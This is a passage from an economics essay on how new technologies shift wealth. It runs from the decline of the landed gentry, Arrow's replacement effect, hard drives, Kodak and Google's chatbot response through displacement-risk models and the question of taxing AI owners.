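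Tax avoidance also explains some of the apparent loss. Bond and Morton cite an estimate by Cummins that hidden wealth accounts for 20–32% of the recorded decline in the fortunes of the richest Britons up to 1992. If so, at least two-thirds of the decline was real.

New wealth explains more of the landed gentry's loss of share than any other cause, particularly before 1914. Cummins finds that the richest 1% still held 73% of English wealth in 1892, so no other class had yet displaced the rich. Landowners were losing their place among the rich to people who owned factories, banks and foreign investments.

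After the First World War, the richest 1%'s share of wealth fell too, reaching 20% by 1992. Waldenström attributes most of this change, in Britain and other Western countries, to ordinary people acquiring houses and pensions, and less to the destruction of old fortunes. Cummins agrees that wealth spread, but he finds that after 1950 it spread only within the richest 30%, and that the typical English person still died owning almost nothing.

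## Established firms: when existing profits and routines delay adoption

The managers of an established company can usually redirect its money whenever they like, whereas a landed family under a settlement often had no right to sell its estate. Many established companies also employ the engineers who understand the new technology best. Law and lack of capital are therefore poor explanations when such a company adopts late. Economists have mostly looked for the reason in the profits it already earns, and management researchers in how it makes decisions.

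### When a warned firm should move first

Suppose an established firm earns 10 a year from an old technology and would earn 14 with a new one. If an entrant adopts the new technology instead, the entrant earns 6 and the established firm's profit falls to 5.

An established firm that expects no entrant gains only 4 a year by adopting because of the replacement effect, which the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. An entrant would gain 6, so if the technology cost 5 a year, only the entrant would buy it.

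Now suppose that an inventor auctions an exclusive licence, so the established firm is certain that if it doesn't get the technology, the entrant will. The established firm would earn 14 with the licence and 5 without it, so the licence is worth 9 to it and still only 6 to the entrant. It can outbid the entrant because a single firm earns 14 from the market, while two competing firms earn 11 between them. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that a firm in this position should pre-empt its rival, even by patenting inventions it is not especially good at developing.

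Most warnings leave a firm somewhere between these extremes. If it thinks an entrant will succeed with probability p, the new technology is worth this much to it:

14 − [10 × (1 − p) + 5 × p] = 4 + 5p

The technology is worth more to the established firm than the entrant's 6 only if p is above 40%. At 30%, it is worth 5.5 to the established firm, so the entrant will pay more. If a warning raises p to 60%, it is worth 7, and the established firm should outbid the entrant. Forewarned firms should therefore adopt early, so the well-known cases of late adoption are harder to explain.

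Even if the established firm wins the auction, it has to pay slightly more than 6 a year for the licence, which leaves it with about 8 instead of the 10 it earned before. A firm can therefore end up poorer even when it responds perfectly to a warning and keeps its whole market.

A slow leader may also be behaving sensibly. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* describes models without uncertainty in which a tiny head start is enough to keep a rival out, so the leader can behave like a monopolist.

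### Why an uncertain invention brings back delay

Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that Gilbert and Newbery's result can reverse because research often fails. As the economics blog yyasuda (2011) explains, an entrant may spend heavily and invent nothing, in which case an established firm that succeeded would only have replaced one monopoly product with another. Even if everybody knows that a rival is trying, the rival's chance of success (p in the example) stays below 100%.

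The effect is strongest when the new technology would wipe out the old one. Suppose the winner earns 14 and the loser earns nothing. The technology is worth 14 to the entrant. It is worth 14 − 10 × (1 − p), or 4 + 10p, to the established firm, where p is the rival's chance of success. That is less than 14 unless the rival is certain to succeed. At even odds, it is 9. The established firm could lose everything, but it has less incentive to invest because it keeps earning 10 until someone succeeds.

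Arrow's result concerned cheaper ways to make an existing product. For a new product, *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that a monopolist selling both the old and new versions can have a stronger incentive to develop it than a newcomer who must compete with the old one. In the paper's model, this happens only if the new product has higher quality. Early digital cameras took much worse pictures than film, so a film company would have had little of this extra incentive.

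An established firm could also let someone else invent the technology, then buy the patent. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, argues that if firms can sell patents, the more efficient inventor always wins the race and nobody needs to patent pre-emptively. In the example, a patent is worth 6 to the entrant and 9 to the established firm. At a price of 7.5 both gain, and the established firm ends up with 6.5 instead of 5.

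Such a deal requires the buyer to believe in the technology. Gans and Hsu point out that an established firm may at first be too unsure of the technology's value to cooperate, so the newcomer has to compete until the firm is convinced. By then the newcomer has customers and can ask for more. *Disruptive Timing* adds that newcomers can delay the established firm's response, or deter it completely, by entering early or holding back.

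### Measuring these effects in hard disk drives

Between the 1970s and the 1990s, makers of computer hard drives moved to smaller and smaller disks, from 14 inches across to 2.5. According to *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2013), only about half of the established makers ever adopted the next size over four such changes, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers. The established makers were hardly surprised by the changes, since the whole industry agreed on which sizes were coming.

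Igami studied the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998. He estimated how readily buyers switched between the two sizes and used this to calculate how much each firm would earn with any given number of rivals. He then worked out what adoption must have cost for the firms' actual decisions to make sense. He used this model to remove one incentive at a time and estimate how far established firms would still have lagged behind newcomers.

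In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2017) removes the replacement effect by splitting each established firm in his model into two independent companies, one making old drives and the other free to make new ones. In this final version of the study, the replacement effect accounts for at least 57% of the gap between established firms and newcomers. The 2013 draft also measured pre-emption, the motive to enter before rivals do. When firms ignored their influence on rivals, the gap grew by 59%, from 10.3 percentage points to 16.5, while removing the replacement effect cut it to 5.3 points. Established firms did try to pre-empt their rivals, as Gilbert and Newbery predicted, and in the draft this motive was slightly stronger than the pull of profits from their old drives.

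The model also explains why some firms never adopted. The estimated chance that an established firm would adopt in a given year rose to 37% in 1988 and then dropped to 1%. About a dozen firms were making the new drives by then, and another could not expect to recover its costs. A firm could therefore have had good reasons both to wait in 1985 and to give up in 1989.

Established firms seemed capable of making new drives. On the model's scale, adoption cost them 1.99, compared with 4.60 for newcomers. But the newcomers' figure included the cost of entering the industry, and they could recover about 4.00 by leaving it. Igami suggests that innovation itself may have cost newcomers only 0.60. If so, newcomers were better at the new technology, and the established firms' advantage was that they were already in the industry.

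These estimates depend on the strong assumption that every firm maximised its profit and correctly understood how the industry would develop. If some managers misjudged the market, their mistakes would appear in the model as incentives or costs. Splitting up the firms wouldn't necessarily have made their owners richer. The new companies adopt earlier partly because they don't count the sales they take from the old ones as a loss.

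### Customers and budgets

Clayton Christensen, whose theory of disruptive innovation came largely from the same industry, put more emphasis on how firms allocate money. Christensen and Bower found that established drive makers led in developing even radical technologies when their existing customers wanted them, but fell behind on simpler technologies that were at first useful only in new markets. Managers gave money and staff to projects for powerful customers and very little to projects without customers.

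Seagate, a leading maker of 5.25-inch drives, had a working 3.5-inch prototype early. It showed customers the prototype and shelved it in 1985, according to Shortform's *Case Studies in Innovation*, which summarises Christensen's book. Computer makers had designed their machines around the larger drive and had little use for the smaller one.

Christensen's finding fits the formula above quite well. If a firm's own customers want a new technology, they will buy it from a rival if they have to, so p is close to 100% and managers compare 14 with 5. If only other buyers want it, the threat seems remote and managers compare 14 with 10. But Christensen thought good managers were misled, whereas Igami's firms know what is coming and still delay. A better forecast would therefore help Christensen's firms much more than Igami's.

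In King and Baatartogtokh's survey, described earlier, experts found all four elements of Christensen's theory in only seven of his 77 cases. The rarest element was overshooting what customers needed, which Digitopoly lists for 17 cases. If the four elements were unrelated, they would still occur together by chance in four or five cases, so seven is weak evidence for a theory in which each element is supposed to lead to the next.

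The experts had simpler explanations for many of the failures. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, they said that hand animation lost to computers because it was too expensive, and that wood-products companies had no realistic way to become plastics producers. In the 29 cases where incumbents did not flounder, the new product sometimes helped their business or served different customers. The survey had 79 experts for 77 cases, so many of the verdicts depend on one person's judgement. But according to Tuck School of Business' *Deflating Disruption Theory*, King and Chris Tucci had already found in two articles, from 1999 and 2001, that the theory had limited predictive power.

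### Knowledge built into a firm's structure

A firm can also adopt a technology promptly, spend heavily and still make a bad product. Henderson and Clark's *Architectural Innovation* (1990) explains this by separating a firm's knowledge of its product's parts from its knowledge of how those parts fit together, which the paper calls architectural knowledge.

Their example is a company that makes large ceiling fans. It has one team for motors and another for blades, and the two meet every week because motor and blade affect each other. The engineers have learned which facts about the motor matter to their colleagues. When they want a quieter fan, they go straight to the solution that worked last time. Nobody has to think about this, so the company's knowledge of how a fan's parts fit together exists mostly in its habits and its organisation chart.

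Then somebody invents a portable fan. It has the same parts, so the company believes it understands the product. But the motor now sits in the room with the user, and its size affects the blade and housing in new ways. The company's teams keep meeting about the old problems. A completely different technology, such as central air conditioning, would at least have made it obvious that they needed to learn something new.

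Xerox invented the core technologies of the plain-paper copier, but when competitors brought out small, reliable copiers in the mid-1970s, Xerox took almost eight years to produce a competitive one and lost half its market share in that time. RCA's engineers built a prototype transistor radio in the mid-1950s, but the company saw little reason to pursue it. Sony used transistor radios to enter the American market, and for years made them with technology licensed from RCA.

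Henderson and Clark tested the idea on photolithographic aligners, machines that help print circuits onto silicon. They interviewed more than a hundred people and collected cost and sales data for every product developed between 1962 and 1986. The first commercial machines pressed a patterned mask against the silicon, which could damage both. Later ones held the mask a small distance away. This seemingly minor change was the first of four in how the parts worked together, and each time a new entrant took the lead.

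The four-out-of-four result is impressive, but Henderson and Clark chose the industry partly because it offered several examples of the problem. The theory also applies only to some technologies, and it would not explain why a firm with a working prototype decided not to sell it.

Managers' beliefs may explain that better. In *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, Tripsas and Gavetti (2000) studied Polaroid, the leader in instant photography, as the industry moved to digital imaging. Polaroid had sold cameras cheaply and made its money on film. Lecture slides by Davies quote managers who believed that all the money in photography was in film, not hardware. According to the slides, Polaroid's sales grew 23% a year from the late 1940s to the late 1970s, so the managers had plenty of evidence for their belief.

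Polaroid had a prototype of a high-resolution digital camera by 1992 but did not sell one until 1996. A camera that used no film made no sense to managers who expected to profit from film. They may have been partly right, because digital cameras turned out to have thin margins.

### Kodak's accurate forecast

Eastman Kodak is the best test of whether a warning helps, because its forecast was accurate. In 1978, the company expected digital photography to replace film in the 2000s, and digital camera sales caught up with film camera sales in 2002. *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2022) reconstructs what Kodak did between those years from the company's archives, its financial filings and interviews with 27 former decision-makers.

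Kodak showed some of the reluctance that Arrow's theory predicts. In the 1950s, the founding director of its research laboratories told a colleague who was working on photocopiers, "I hate to see you doing it", because the work would help others to displace film. In 1975 a Kodak engineer, Steve Sasson, built the first portable digital camera. The company patented it but did not sell it. Managers worried about film sales and doubted that customers would pay much for blurry pictures on a television screen.

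But Kodak did invest in the technology, spending a third of its research budget on digital work from the early 1980s. In 1986 it built the first image sensor with more than a million pixels. In 1991 it released a digital camera for professionals, priced at $20,000 to $25,000, and by 1994 it had sold 974.

Almost nobody wanted a digital camera yet. In the 1980s, four-fifths of the film cameras in use had cost less than $50, and they took pictures as good as those of a digital camera with more than two million pixels. Digital cameras also needed better batteries, computers and printers, most of which other companies had to develop. Kodak expected to break even on digital products in 1997 but lost $440 million on them. Film was still growing and very profitable, which Vinokurova and Kapoor call an "illusion of resilience".

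Kodak's forecast was about right for the market as a whole, but investing based on it was expensive. If the company could have earned 8% a year elsewhere, every dollar it spent in 1982 had to bring in $4.66 by 2002 to match that return.

Kodak had the largest share of digital camera sales in the United States in 2004 and 2005. Its consumer digital cameras had begun to make a profit in late 2003, but far too little to replace the profit from film.

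Kodak differs from the firm in the first example, where the new technology earned more than the old one if a single company controlled it. No company could control digital cameras, since Sony, Canon and others could make them too. Suppose film had earned Kodak 10 a year and the leading position in digital cameras was worth 2. Adopting early might secure the 2, but nothing Kodak did with digital cameras would restore its profits from film.

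Kodak's managers knew this and looked for profits elsewhere. They bought Sterling Drug, a pharmaceutical company, for $5.1 billion in 1988. The board dismissed the chief executive in 1993, partly because the purchase hadn't paid off, and his successor sold the drug and chemical businesses. In the mid-1990s, senior managers tried to sell Kodak itself and held talks with companies including Intel, Hewlett-Packard and Procter & Gamble. A later chief executive bet on inkjet printers, but Kodak ran short of cash and sought bankruptcy protection in 2012.

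Vinokurova and Kapoor conclude that inertia is a poor explanation for Kodak's failure. They blame high expectations, uncertainty and the long delay before customers wanted digital cameras. In their published article, *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (2025), they also emphasise how hard it is to meet high expectations in an uncertain market. The former managers they interviewed had an obvious reason to say they had tried, but the archives confirm the spending and the products.

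Kodak was probably more at fault than they suggest. It judged every new business against the profits from film, which made good opportunities seem disappointing. This is close to the replacement effect. Old routines also did some damage. Kodak designed its Photo CD, which stored film pictures in digital form, for business users such as estate agents. It then marketed the product to families, because the consumer division was the largest and had the most money to spend. Families didn't buy it. This resembles the problem Christensen described, although here it spoiled a launch rather than preventing one.

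### Assets that kept their value

Kodak's decline is harder to blame on a lack of effort when compared with Fujifilm, which made similar efforts and survived the shift to digital photography in good health. The two companies spent similar percentages of their sales on research. Vinokurova and Kapoor note that both sold products combining film with electronics, and both moved into pharmaceuticals, drawing on their knowledge of chemistry. The companies also worked together on a new film format, but in 1997 sales of cameras for it were less than half the eight million they expected.

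Fujifilm used its chemical expertise to make cosmetics as well as the display coatings described earlier, while Kodak separated from its chemical business in 1994 to concentrate on pictures. Fujifilm was also much smaller, with 81,000 employees at its peak compared with Kodak's 145,000 or more in the 1980s, so it needed less new income to survive. These differences could plausibly explain how Fujifilm survived without winning in digital cameras, but with only two companies it is impossible to rule out luck.

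The makers of typesetting machines had something that remained useful in the new market itself. Their machines prepared text for printing, first by casting letters in hot metal, then photographically and later with digital equipment. Each change made much of their engineering knowledge obsolete, and newcomers often built better machines. In a 1997 history of the industry, Mary Tripsas showed that established firms such as Mergenthaler Linotype nevertheless survived, largely because they owned libraries of typefaces. Printers and publishers wanted to go on using the typefaces they knew, and a newcomer could not quickly reproduce hundreds of them. (The printers' unions, which had no such library, had to bargain over the same changes.)

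Kodak's experience fits this explanation. Its complementary assets were its film factories, its brand and its place in drugstores and photo shops. People with a digital camera and a computer needed no film and had few reasons to visit those shops. Only one combined product made Kodak a profit, a kiosk in the same shops where customers could edit and print pictures. Kodak had the opposite problem in photocopiers. Its 1976 machine alarmed Xerox, but Kodak did not build the national sales and service network it needed to compete.

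A company's complementary assets may therefore be a better guide to its prospects than how early it starts work on the new technology. They are also easier to check in advance. A manager in 1985 couldn't have known when digital cameras would sell, but could have asked whether people who bought them would still need film processing.

### Google and the chatbot

In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design that today's large language models are built on. Google had a conversational model by 2021 but did not offer it to the general public. OpenAI, a much smaller company, released ChatGPT in November 2022 and quickly took the lead in chatbots.

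The replacement effect offers an obvious explanation. Advertising in search results brought in more than half the revenue of Google's parent company in 2022. A chatbot's answer left less room for advertisements than a page of links and cost more to produce. As long as no competitor had a popular chatbot, Google had little to gain by launching one. Managers also feared that false answers would damage the company's established reputation.

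The release of ChatGPT made a new competitor's entry certain, so p in the formula rose to 100% and Google had to compare 14 with 5. Google announced its own chatbot within about ten weeks and merged its two main AI laboratories the following April. In late 2026, it is again among the leading developers of AI models, along with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Google's recovery is hard to reconcile with the idea that an established firm's habits will defeat it however much it spends. Google had to reorganise, but it took less than the eight years Xerox had needed. Its position was also closer to Linotype's than Kodak's, because it had complementary assets that were at least as useful for chatbots as for search: its own AI chips, huge data centres, plenty of cash, and products that billions of people already used.

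Pre-emption theory explains Google's behavior less well. It predicts that a company that foresaw the threat would try to secure the technology for itself, but Google published it. Google probably could not have kept the idea secret for long, and publishing helped it recruit researchers. But publishing also let newcomers build on the invention, and because they did not own Google's search business, they did not share its reasons to wait.

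Google's return to the front also doesn't guarantee that it will keep its profits. If several companies offer equally good chatbots, competition may leave the leaders with thin margins, as it did in digital cameras. Google could then earn less than it did from search, despite having adopted the new technology successfully.

### Companies and their owners

A company can disappear while its owners do well. Blank's *Blind to Disruption* gives the popular account that, of the more than 4,000 American carriage firms at the start of the twentieth century, only Studebaker became a carmaker. Most of the others were small and could not have afforded a car factory.

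Counting companies leaves out individuals who moved from carriages to cars. William Durant, who co-founded a large carriage company that never made a car, invested his fortune in the car industry and set up General Motors in 1908. The Fisher brothers left a carriage firm to make car bodies, and General Motors bought a controlling stake in their business in 1919. Durant later lost control of General Motors and died penniless, so he gained wealth from the new technology but did not keep it.

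Kodak's shareholders could have done something similar with much less effort. They could have bought shares in Sony and Canon throughout the years when Kodak was struggling to match them. An investor who owned a little of every company in the industry would have lost money on Kodak and made some of it back on its rivals. If Kodak had paid out the $5.1 billion it spent on Sterling Drug, its shareholders could have chosen how to invest it.

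Managers have reason to prefer keeping the money in the company, because their salaries and standing depend on its survival. Employees are in a weaker position than managers or shareholders. A worker at a Kodak film factory could not work for several companies at once to spread the risk, and skill in making film was worth little elsewhere.

Moving wealth out of a declining firm works only if there is another investment to put it into. Durant could buy into carmakers while they were still small and short of money, and Kodak's shareholders could buy shares in its main rivals, which had been listed on stock exchanges for decades.

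## Missing markets: claims on future firms that cannot be bought in advance

A saver who owns a little of every listed company avoids the mistake of investors who backed the wrong railway. Her share of wealth can still fall, because much of the wealth from a new technology may go to companies that nobody has founded yet, and she can't buy shares in those.

### What an owner of the whole market misses

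Suppose all listed companies are worth 1,000 and a saver owns 1% of each, worth 10. New companies worth 20 then join the exchange. Their founders and early backers already own them, so the saver now has 10 out of 1,020, or 0.98%. To get back to 1%, she has to spend another 0.20 on shares in the new companies. If new companies add 2% to the market's value every year and she invests no more money, her share will halve in 35 years.

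During the twentieth century, share prices and dividends grew about two percentage points a year more slowly than the economy, according to Bernstein and Arnott (2003) in *Earnings Growth*. They explain that new enterprises produce much of an economy's growth, and that this part adds nothing to the earnings of existing companies. Gârleanu and Panageas (2022), in *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth*, found that total American dividends also grew about two percentage points a year faster than the dividends on one share of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They attribute most of this gap to new companies joining the index.

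This gap probably overstates how much founders gained at other shareholders' expense. If a new company is worth 20 but has spent 15 of its investors' money on buildings and machines, only 5 is new wealth. A saver can also close the gap by reinvesting dividends. If her shares pay a 3% dividend, she receives 0.30 a year and can keep her 1% by reinvesting two-thirds of it. Those who lose share are mainly people who spend their investment income, as many landed families did.

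Even very rich investors have lost ground to newcomers. Gârleanu and Panageas followed the families on the 2003 *Forbes* list of American billionaires. By 2016 their combined wealth had roughly doubled, while the wealth of all billionaires had quadrupled. The typical family on the 2003 list did about as well as the S&P 500. The comparison with all billionaires is a little unfair to these families, because the later total includes everyone who had passed a billion dollars since 2003, some helped by inflation. Still, most of the families did not keep up, even though they had good advisers and access to private deals.

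### Two generations that cannot trade

*Displacement risk and asset returns* (Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas, 2012) models this problem. In the model, innovation makes the whole economy richer but increases competition for existing companies and workers, so old companies earn less and older workers' skills lose value. Displacement risk is the danger that innovation will move income from people already in the economy to those who arrive later.

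Suppose an older generation owns every company, worth 100 in total. The next generation will bring either modest improvements or a radical invention, with even odds. After modest improvements, the old companies are worth 110 and the new ones 10. After a radical invention, the old companies are worth 90 and the new ones 60. The radical invention makes the economy richer (150 instead of 120) and the older generation poorer. Diversifying won't help the older generation, because it already owns every existing share.

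The two generations could insure each other. The older one could agree to pay the newcomers 10 after modest improvements and receive 10 from them after a radical invention. It would then have 100 in either case, and the newcomers would have 20 or 50 instead of 10 or 60, so both would face less risk. But the newcomers are children or not yet born when they would have to sign the contract, and nobody knows which of them will come up with the invention.

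Older households can also lose share while growing richer. In HuffPost's *Innovation Poses Risks for Older Workers and Firms*, Leonid Kogan imagines an economy where every household consumes $100,000 a year. Ten years later, the older households consume $120,000 and newer ones $200,000, with one newer household for every four older ones. Average consumption has risen 36%, but the older households' consumption has risen only 20%. They make up 80% of households but account for 71% of consumption.

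Gârleanu and colleagues used differences in consumption between generations of households to estimate the size of displacement risk, and found support for their model. But the model assumes that people born at the same time fare equally well, and most inequality in America is between people of similar ages. Kogan and two other economists therefore built a second model, in which only a few people in each generation gain from innovation.

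### Selling ideas that nobody has had yet

In the model in *Left Behind* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman, 2018), inventors sell ideas for new projects to companies. The two sides bargain, so the company's shareholders get only part of what an idea is worth. "Inventor" here means everyone who shares in the value of a new project except the owners of publicly traded securities. That includes founders, employees of start-ups, highly skilled staff, venture capitalists and the executives who decide how to use a new idea.

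An inventor can sell her existing ideas but not her future ones. If outsiders bought everything she might invent over the next thirty years, she would have little reason to invent anything, and they couldn't force her to. Any workable contract has to leave her a good part of the gain.

Owning the company where an idea begins may not be enough either. Kogan and colleagues cite a study of fast-growing American firms in which 71% of founders said they had copied or adapted an idea from a previous job. An employee who can leave and start a rival company is in a strong position to ask for more money.

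Each household in the model has a 0.13% chance each year of having a valuable idea, or about 5% over a 40-year working life. Successful inventors gain a little of everyone else's share of wealth. Suppose 100 households own 1 each, and an innovation moves a tenth of all their wealth to one of them. That household now has 10.9 and the other 99 have 0.9 each. The average is still 1, but the typical household has lost 10%.

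The size of the loss depends on the kind of innovation. Some improvements, such as better ways of organising work, make existing equipment more productive, so its owners gain. Others, such as the power loom, require buying new equipment. In the model, this second kind initially reduces the total value of the stock market, because existing assets lose more value than companies' future opportunities gain. An investor who owns the whole market therefore becomes poorer at first.

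Kogan and colleagues fitted the model to data on the American economy, companies and share returns. Their best estimate is that inventors receive 77% of the value of new projects and public shareholders 23%, but the standard error is 39 percentage points, so the data are consistent with almost any division. Two other facts make a large share for inventors plausible. When a company is taken over, its original owners usually get most of the gain from the deal. Venture capital firms add a lot of value to start-ups, but investors in their funds seem to receive almost none of it.

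### Growth shares and land as insurance

New technology tends to help growth companies and hurt value companies, so an investor who fears displacement can insure against some of it by buying growth shares. A growth share is expensive compared with the company's existing assets because buyers expect the company to find profitable new projects. A value share is cheap by the same measure, usually because most of the company's worth is in its current business.

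The insurance has been expensive. Between 1936 and 2010, the tenth of American companies with the cheapest shares by this measure returned about 7 percentage points a year more than the tenth with the most expensive. In *Left Behind*, investors accept the lower return on growth shares partly because they care a lot about keeping up with other people. The best-fitting version of the model puts a weight of about 80% on a household's consumption relative to everyone else's. Someone who cared only about their level of wealth would have less reason to pay for this protection.

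Patents provide a more direct test. Kogan and colleagues estimated each patent's value from the rise in the company's share price when the government granted it. When rivals in the same industry produced more valuable patents, growth companies' profits fell only about a third as much as value companies' profits. After the value of new patents rose across the economy, the top 0.1% also tended to receive a larger share of the top 1%'s income.

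These results fit the theory, but they omit private companies and unpatented inventions. The model also matches share returns best when investors are implausibly averse to risk, and the match is somewhat worse when their risk aversion is limited to a more normal level.

Investors can also put money into young private companies through funds. Gârleanu and Panageas (2025), in a later version of *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth*, add such funds to the 2012 model and find that they give only partial protection. Founders keep part of each company, and each fund can invest in only some of them. Since a handful of newcomers earn nearly all the profits, an investor may pick a fund that misses them. She then bears the risk of investing in start-ups without protection against the ones that displace the companies whose shares she already holds.

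Gârleanu and Panageas expect land and raw materials to be better protection, because new and old companies both need them. British history supports this for land in growing towns but not for farmland.

### A household facing sudden AI growth

In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) applies displacement risk to AI. Andrew Chen is an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, but AI agents wrote most of the paper. He gave them a short outline and 25 tests the paper had to pass, chose the best of five drafts, and corrected some errors by hand. He wrote the preface himself, and in it he warns of a mistake in one of the main results.

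The model has two groups: a typical household that invests in public markets, and AI owners. Three ideas do most of the work:

- The household's share is the fraction of all consumption that it gets.
- The displacement factor is the number that multiplies this share if AI suddenly becomes far more productive. A factor of 0.5 halves the share.
- Restricted equity is ownership that the public cannot buy, such as founders' stakes, shares in companies that have not yet listed, and claims on companies that do not yet exist.

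In the main example, total output rises by half and the displacement factor is 0.5, so the household's consumption is multiplied by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, a fall of 25%. Suppose total consumption was 100 and the household had 70 of it. The total rises to 150, but the household's consumption falls to 52.5. The AI owners' consumption rises from 30 to 97.5, which includes all 50 of the growth and 17.5 that the household had before.

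The model shows what the household would do if it expected this loss and could not buy restricted equity. It assumes the loss without describing how AI would replace workers or how companies would compete.

Such a household would pay a lot for listed AI shares, because their dividends are highest when it is poorest. After the jump in AI productivity, dividends on AI shares are 3.2 times as high as before, and dividends on other shares are 1.2 times as high. At the level of risk aversion Chen uses, an extra dollar would also be worth about 3.2 times as much as before to a household that has just lost a quarter of its consumption.

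If the household thinks the jump has a 1% chance each year, AI shares cost 26.5 times their annual dividend and other shares cost 13.3 times theirs. At 0.5%, the figures are 15.5 and 11.1. A risk of human extinction narrows the gap between the two, because insurance has no value to a household that doesn't survive. If the jump has a one-in-five chance of causing extinction, the figures at a 1% annual chance of the jump are 20.5 and 12.0.

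At these prices, AI shares pay dividends of 3.8% a year and other shares 7.5%, so a buyer who chooses AI shares gives up about half her dividend income for insurance she may never need. One family could protect itself fully by buying enough AI shares, but the public as a whole can own only the shares that are for sale. Once it owns all of them, further demand only raises their price.

There is little evidence yet that this explains the high price of AI shares. The technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, which fits the model. But growing profits or optimism could have had the same effect, and the paper acknowledges that earnings growth explains part of the difference.

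### Opposing AI that is good on average

The paper's next result, Proposition 3, is that households might reasonably try to stop AI that would make them richer on average. Chen says in the preface that the proposition is wrong as written and holds only if the model leaves out the risk of extinction.

In the paper's example, the household can stop AI development by permanently giving up 1% of its consumption. If it allows development and the jump comes, there is a 70% chance that its consumption will rise from 100 to 214 and a 30% chance that it will fall to 75. The average is about 172, but a very cautious household would still give up the 1% because it cares so much about the bad outcome, even if the risk of extinction is zero. If the household could buy restricted equity, it could secure 150 in both cases and would let AI development go ahead.

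The example depends heavily on the household's risk aversion, which it sets at 10, whereas the share prices above assume 4. At 4, the household would let AI go ahead even if stopping it cost nothing. The good outcome is also oddly favorable to the household, which ends up with everything while the AI owners end up with nothing. The result gives one possible reason for opposing AI, and people may have others, such as fear of losing control of it.

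### When transfers become affordable

If people can't buy insurance against displacement, a government could tax the AI owners afterwards and give the money to everybody else. Administration and fraud would waste some of the money, and in Chen's model the fraction wasted rises with the tax rate. Under the paper's most pessimistic assumption, a 30% tax wastes 27% of what it collects.

The table applies this assumption to a household that starts with 70 out of 100. The last column gives the tax on the AI owners' consumption that would bring the household back to 70.

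| | Total | Household | AI owners | Tax needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | 100 | 70 | 30 | none |
| Output up by half, household's share halved | 150 | 52.5 | 97.5 | 22.5% |
| Output up tenfold, household's share cut to a twentieth | 1,000 | 35 | 965 | under 4% |

In the tenfold case, the household loses half its consumption if the government does nothing, but a very small tax would make up the loss. A 30% tax would give the household about 246 after waste, or 3.5 times what it had before. In the smaller case, the same tax would leave it with about 74. So transfers become affordable when the economy grows enough for a small fraction of the owners' gains to cover the household's losses.

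Restoring the household's consumption to its earlier level of 70 would give it only 7% of the new total of 1,000, compared with 70% before. The model also assumes that the government can collect the tax and that taxing the owners does not slow growth.

A tax on the owners of AI companies might also miss some of the winners. *Left Behind* counts skilled employees as inventors, and in a newer model from *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), the workers who build AI gain most. In that model, compensating the losers without leaving anybody worse off requires taxing these workers as well as profits. During the transition, the gains from growth can be smaller than the wages that displaced workers lose.

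### How much of the gain innovators keep

These models concern who owns new companies, but most of the benefit of past innovations went to people who owned no part of them. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004). Nearly all the rest reached buyers, mainly as lower prices.

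Innovators keep so little of the benefit because competitors copy or improve on successful products. Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept 7% of the benefit at first and that this profit then shrank by 20% a year. At those rates, if an innovation is worth 100 a year to society, the innovator gets 7 in the first year, 5.6 in the second and less than 1 after ten years. The share varies widely between industries. Drug companies with strong patents can keep much more, while almost all the benefit of better weather forecasting goes to the people who use it.

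Investors have previously overestimated the percentage of an innovation's value that companies keep. Nordhaus calculated that if internet and computer companies could have kept 90% of the value they created, the faster innovation of the late 1990s would have made them worth $6 trillion more. Their shares rose by about that much between 1995 and 2000. If the companies had kept the historical percentage, the increase should have been about $400 billion.

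Combining Nordhaus's estimate with the one in *Left Behind* suggests that if an innovation is worth 1,000, users get roughly 978, inventors 17 and public shareholders 5. The 17 and the 5 are much less certain than the 978 because the estimate of how inventors and shareholders divide the profit is so imprecise.

Most of the 978 never becomes wealth, because when goods get cheaper, people usually spend the money they save. Shares of wealth therefore depend mostly on who gets the other 22, and a family can get none of that 22 and still be much better off. The hand-loom weavers, however, lost far more in wages than they saved on cheaper cloth.

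Nordhaus's estimate also casts doubt on Chen's main example, in which AI owners gain more than the whole economy does. If AI companies compete as hard as earlier innovators did, prices should fall and households should keep much more. But Nordhaus's data come from an economy in which most people could earn a living from work. If AI replaced most workers, cheap goods might not make up for their lost wages.

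### When existing owners can get a larger part

A newcomer's success doesn't always come at the expense of existing shareholders, because an established company can buy the newcomer. But the purchase price limits how much the buyer's shareholders gain. Suppose a newcomer is worth 60 on its own and 100 as part of an established company. If the established company pays 90, its shareholders gain 10 and the newcomer's owners gain 30.

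Outside investors also get a larger share of the gains when a new technology needs a lot of capital. Kogan and colleagues suggest that inventors take most of the gain because good ideas are scarcer than capital. A founder building a company worth 100 can sell as little as 10% of it if she needs to raise 10, but must sell at least 60% if she needs 60. AI companies that need enormous data centres may therefore have to give investors a larger stake than software companies did, but the public will get part of that stake only if it can buy shares early.

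Railways needed so much capital that their promoters sold shares to the public, including landowners, before building the lines. Missing markets therefore cannot explain why landowners who did not invest lost part of their share of wealth to the new industry.

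## Bargaining: why losers seldom secure compensation, and groups that did

People who can't buy into a new industry might get some of its wealth by demanding payment for letting it go ahead. If the technology creates more wealth than it destroys, the winners can afford to pay. Suppose a town's employers earn 60 and its craftsmen 40. A machine would raise their combined income from 100 to 130, but the employers would get 100 and the craftsmen 30. If the employers paid the craftsmen 15, they would have 85 and the craftsmen 45, so both would have more than they did before the machine.

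The Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase, holds that people will reach bargains that benefit everyone involved if negotiating costs nothing. The economist Daron Acemoglu argued in a 2003 paper that this doesn't happen in politics because nobody can enforce a contract against the people who control the state, as a court can between two companies. Acemoglu's *Nobel Lecture* (2025) extends the argument to technology, since a society's choice of technology also affects how it can divide what it produces.

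### Promises that nobody can enforce

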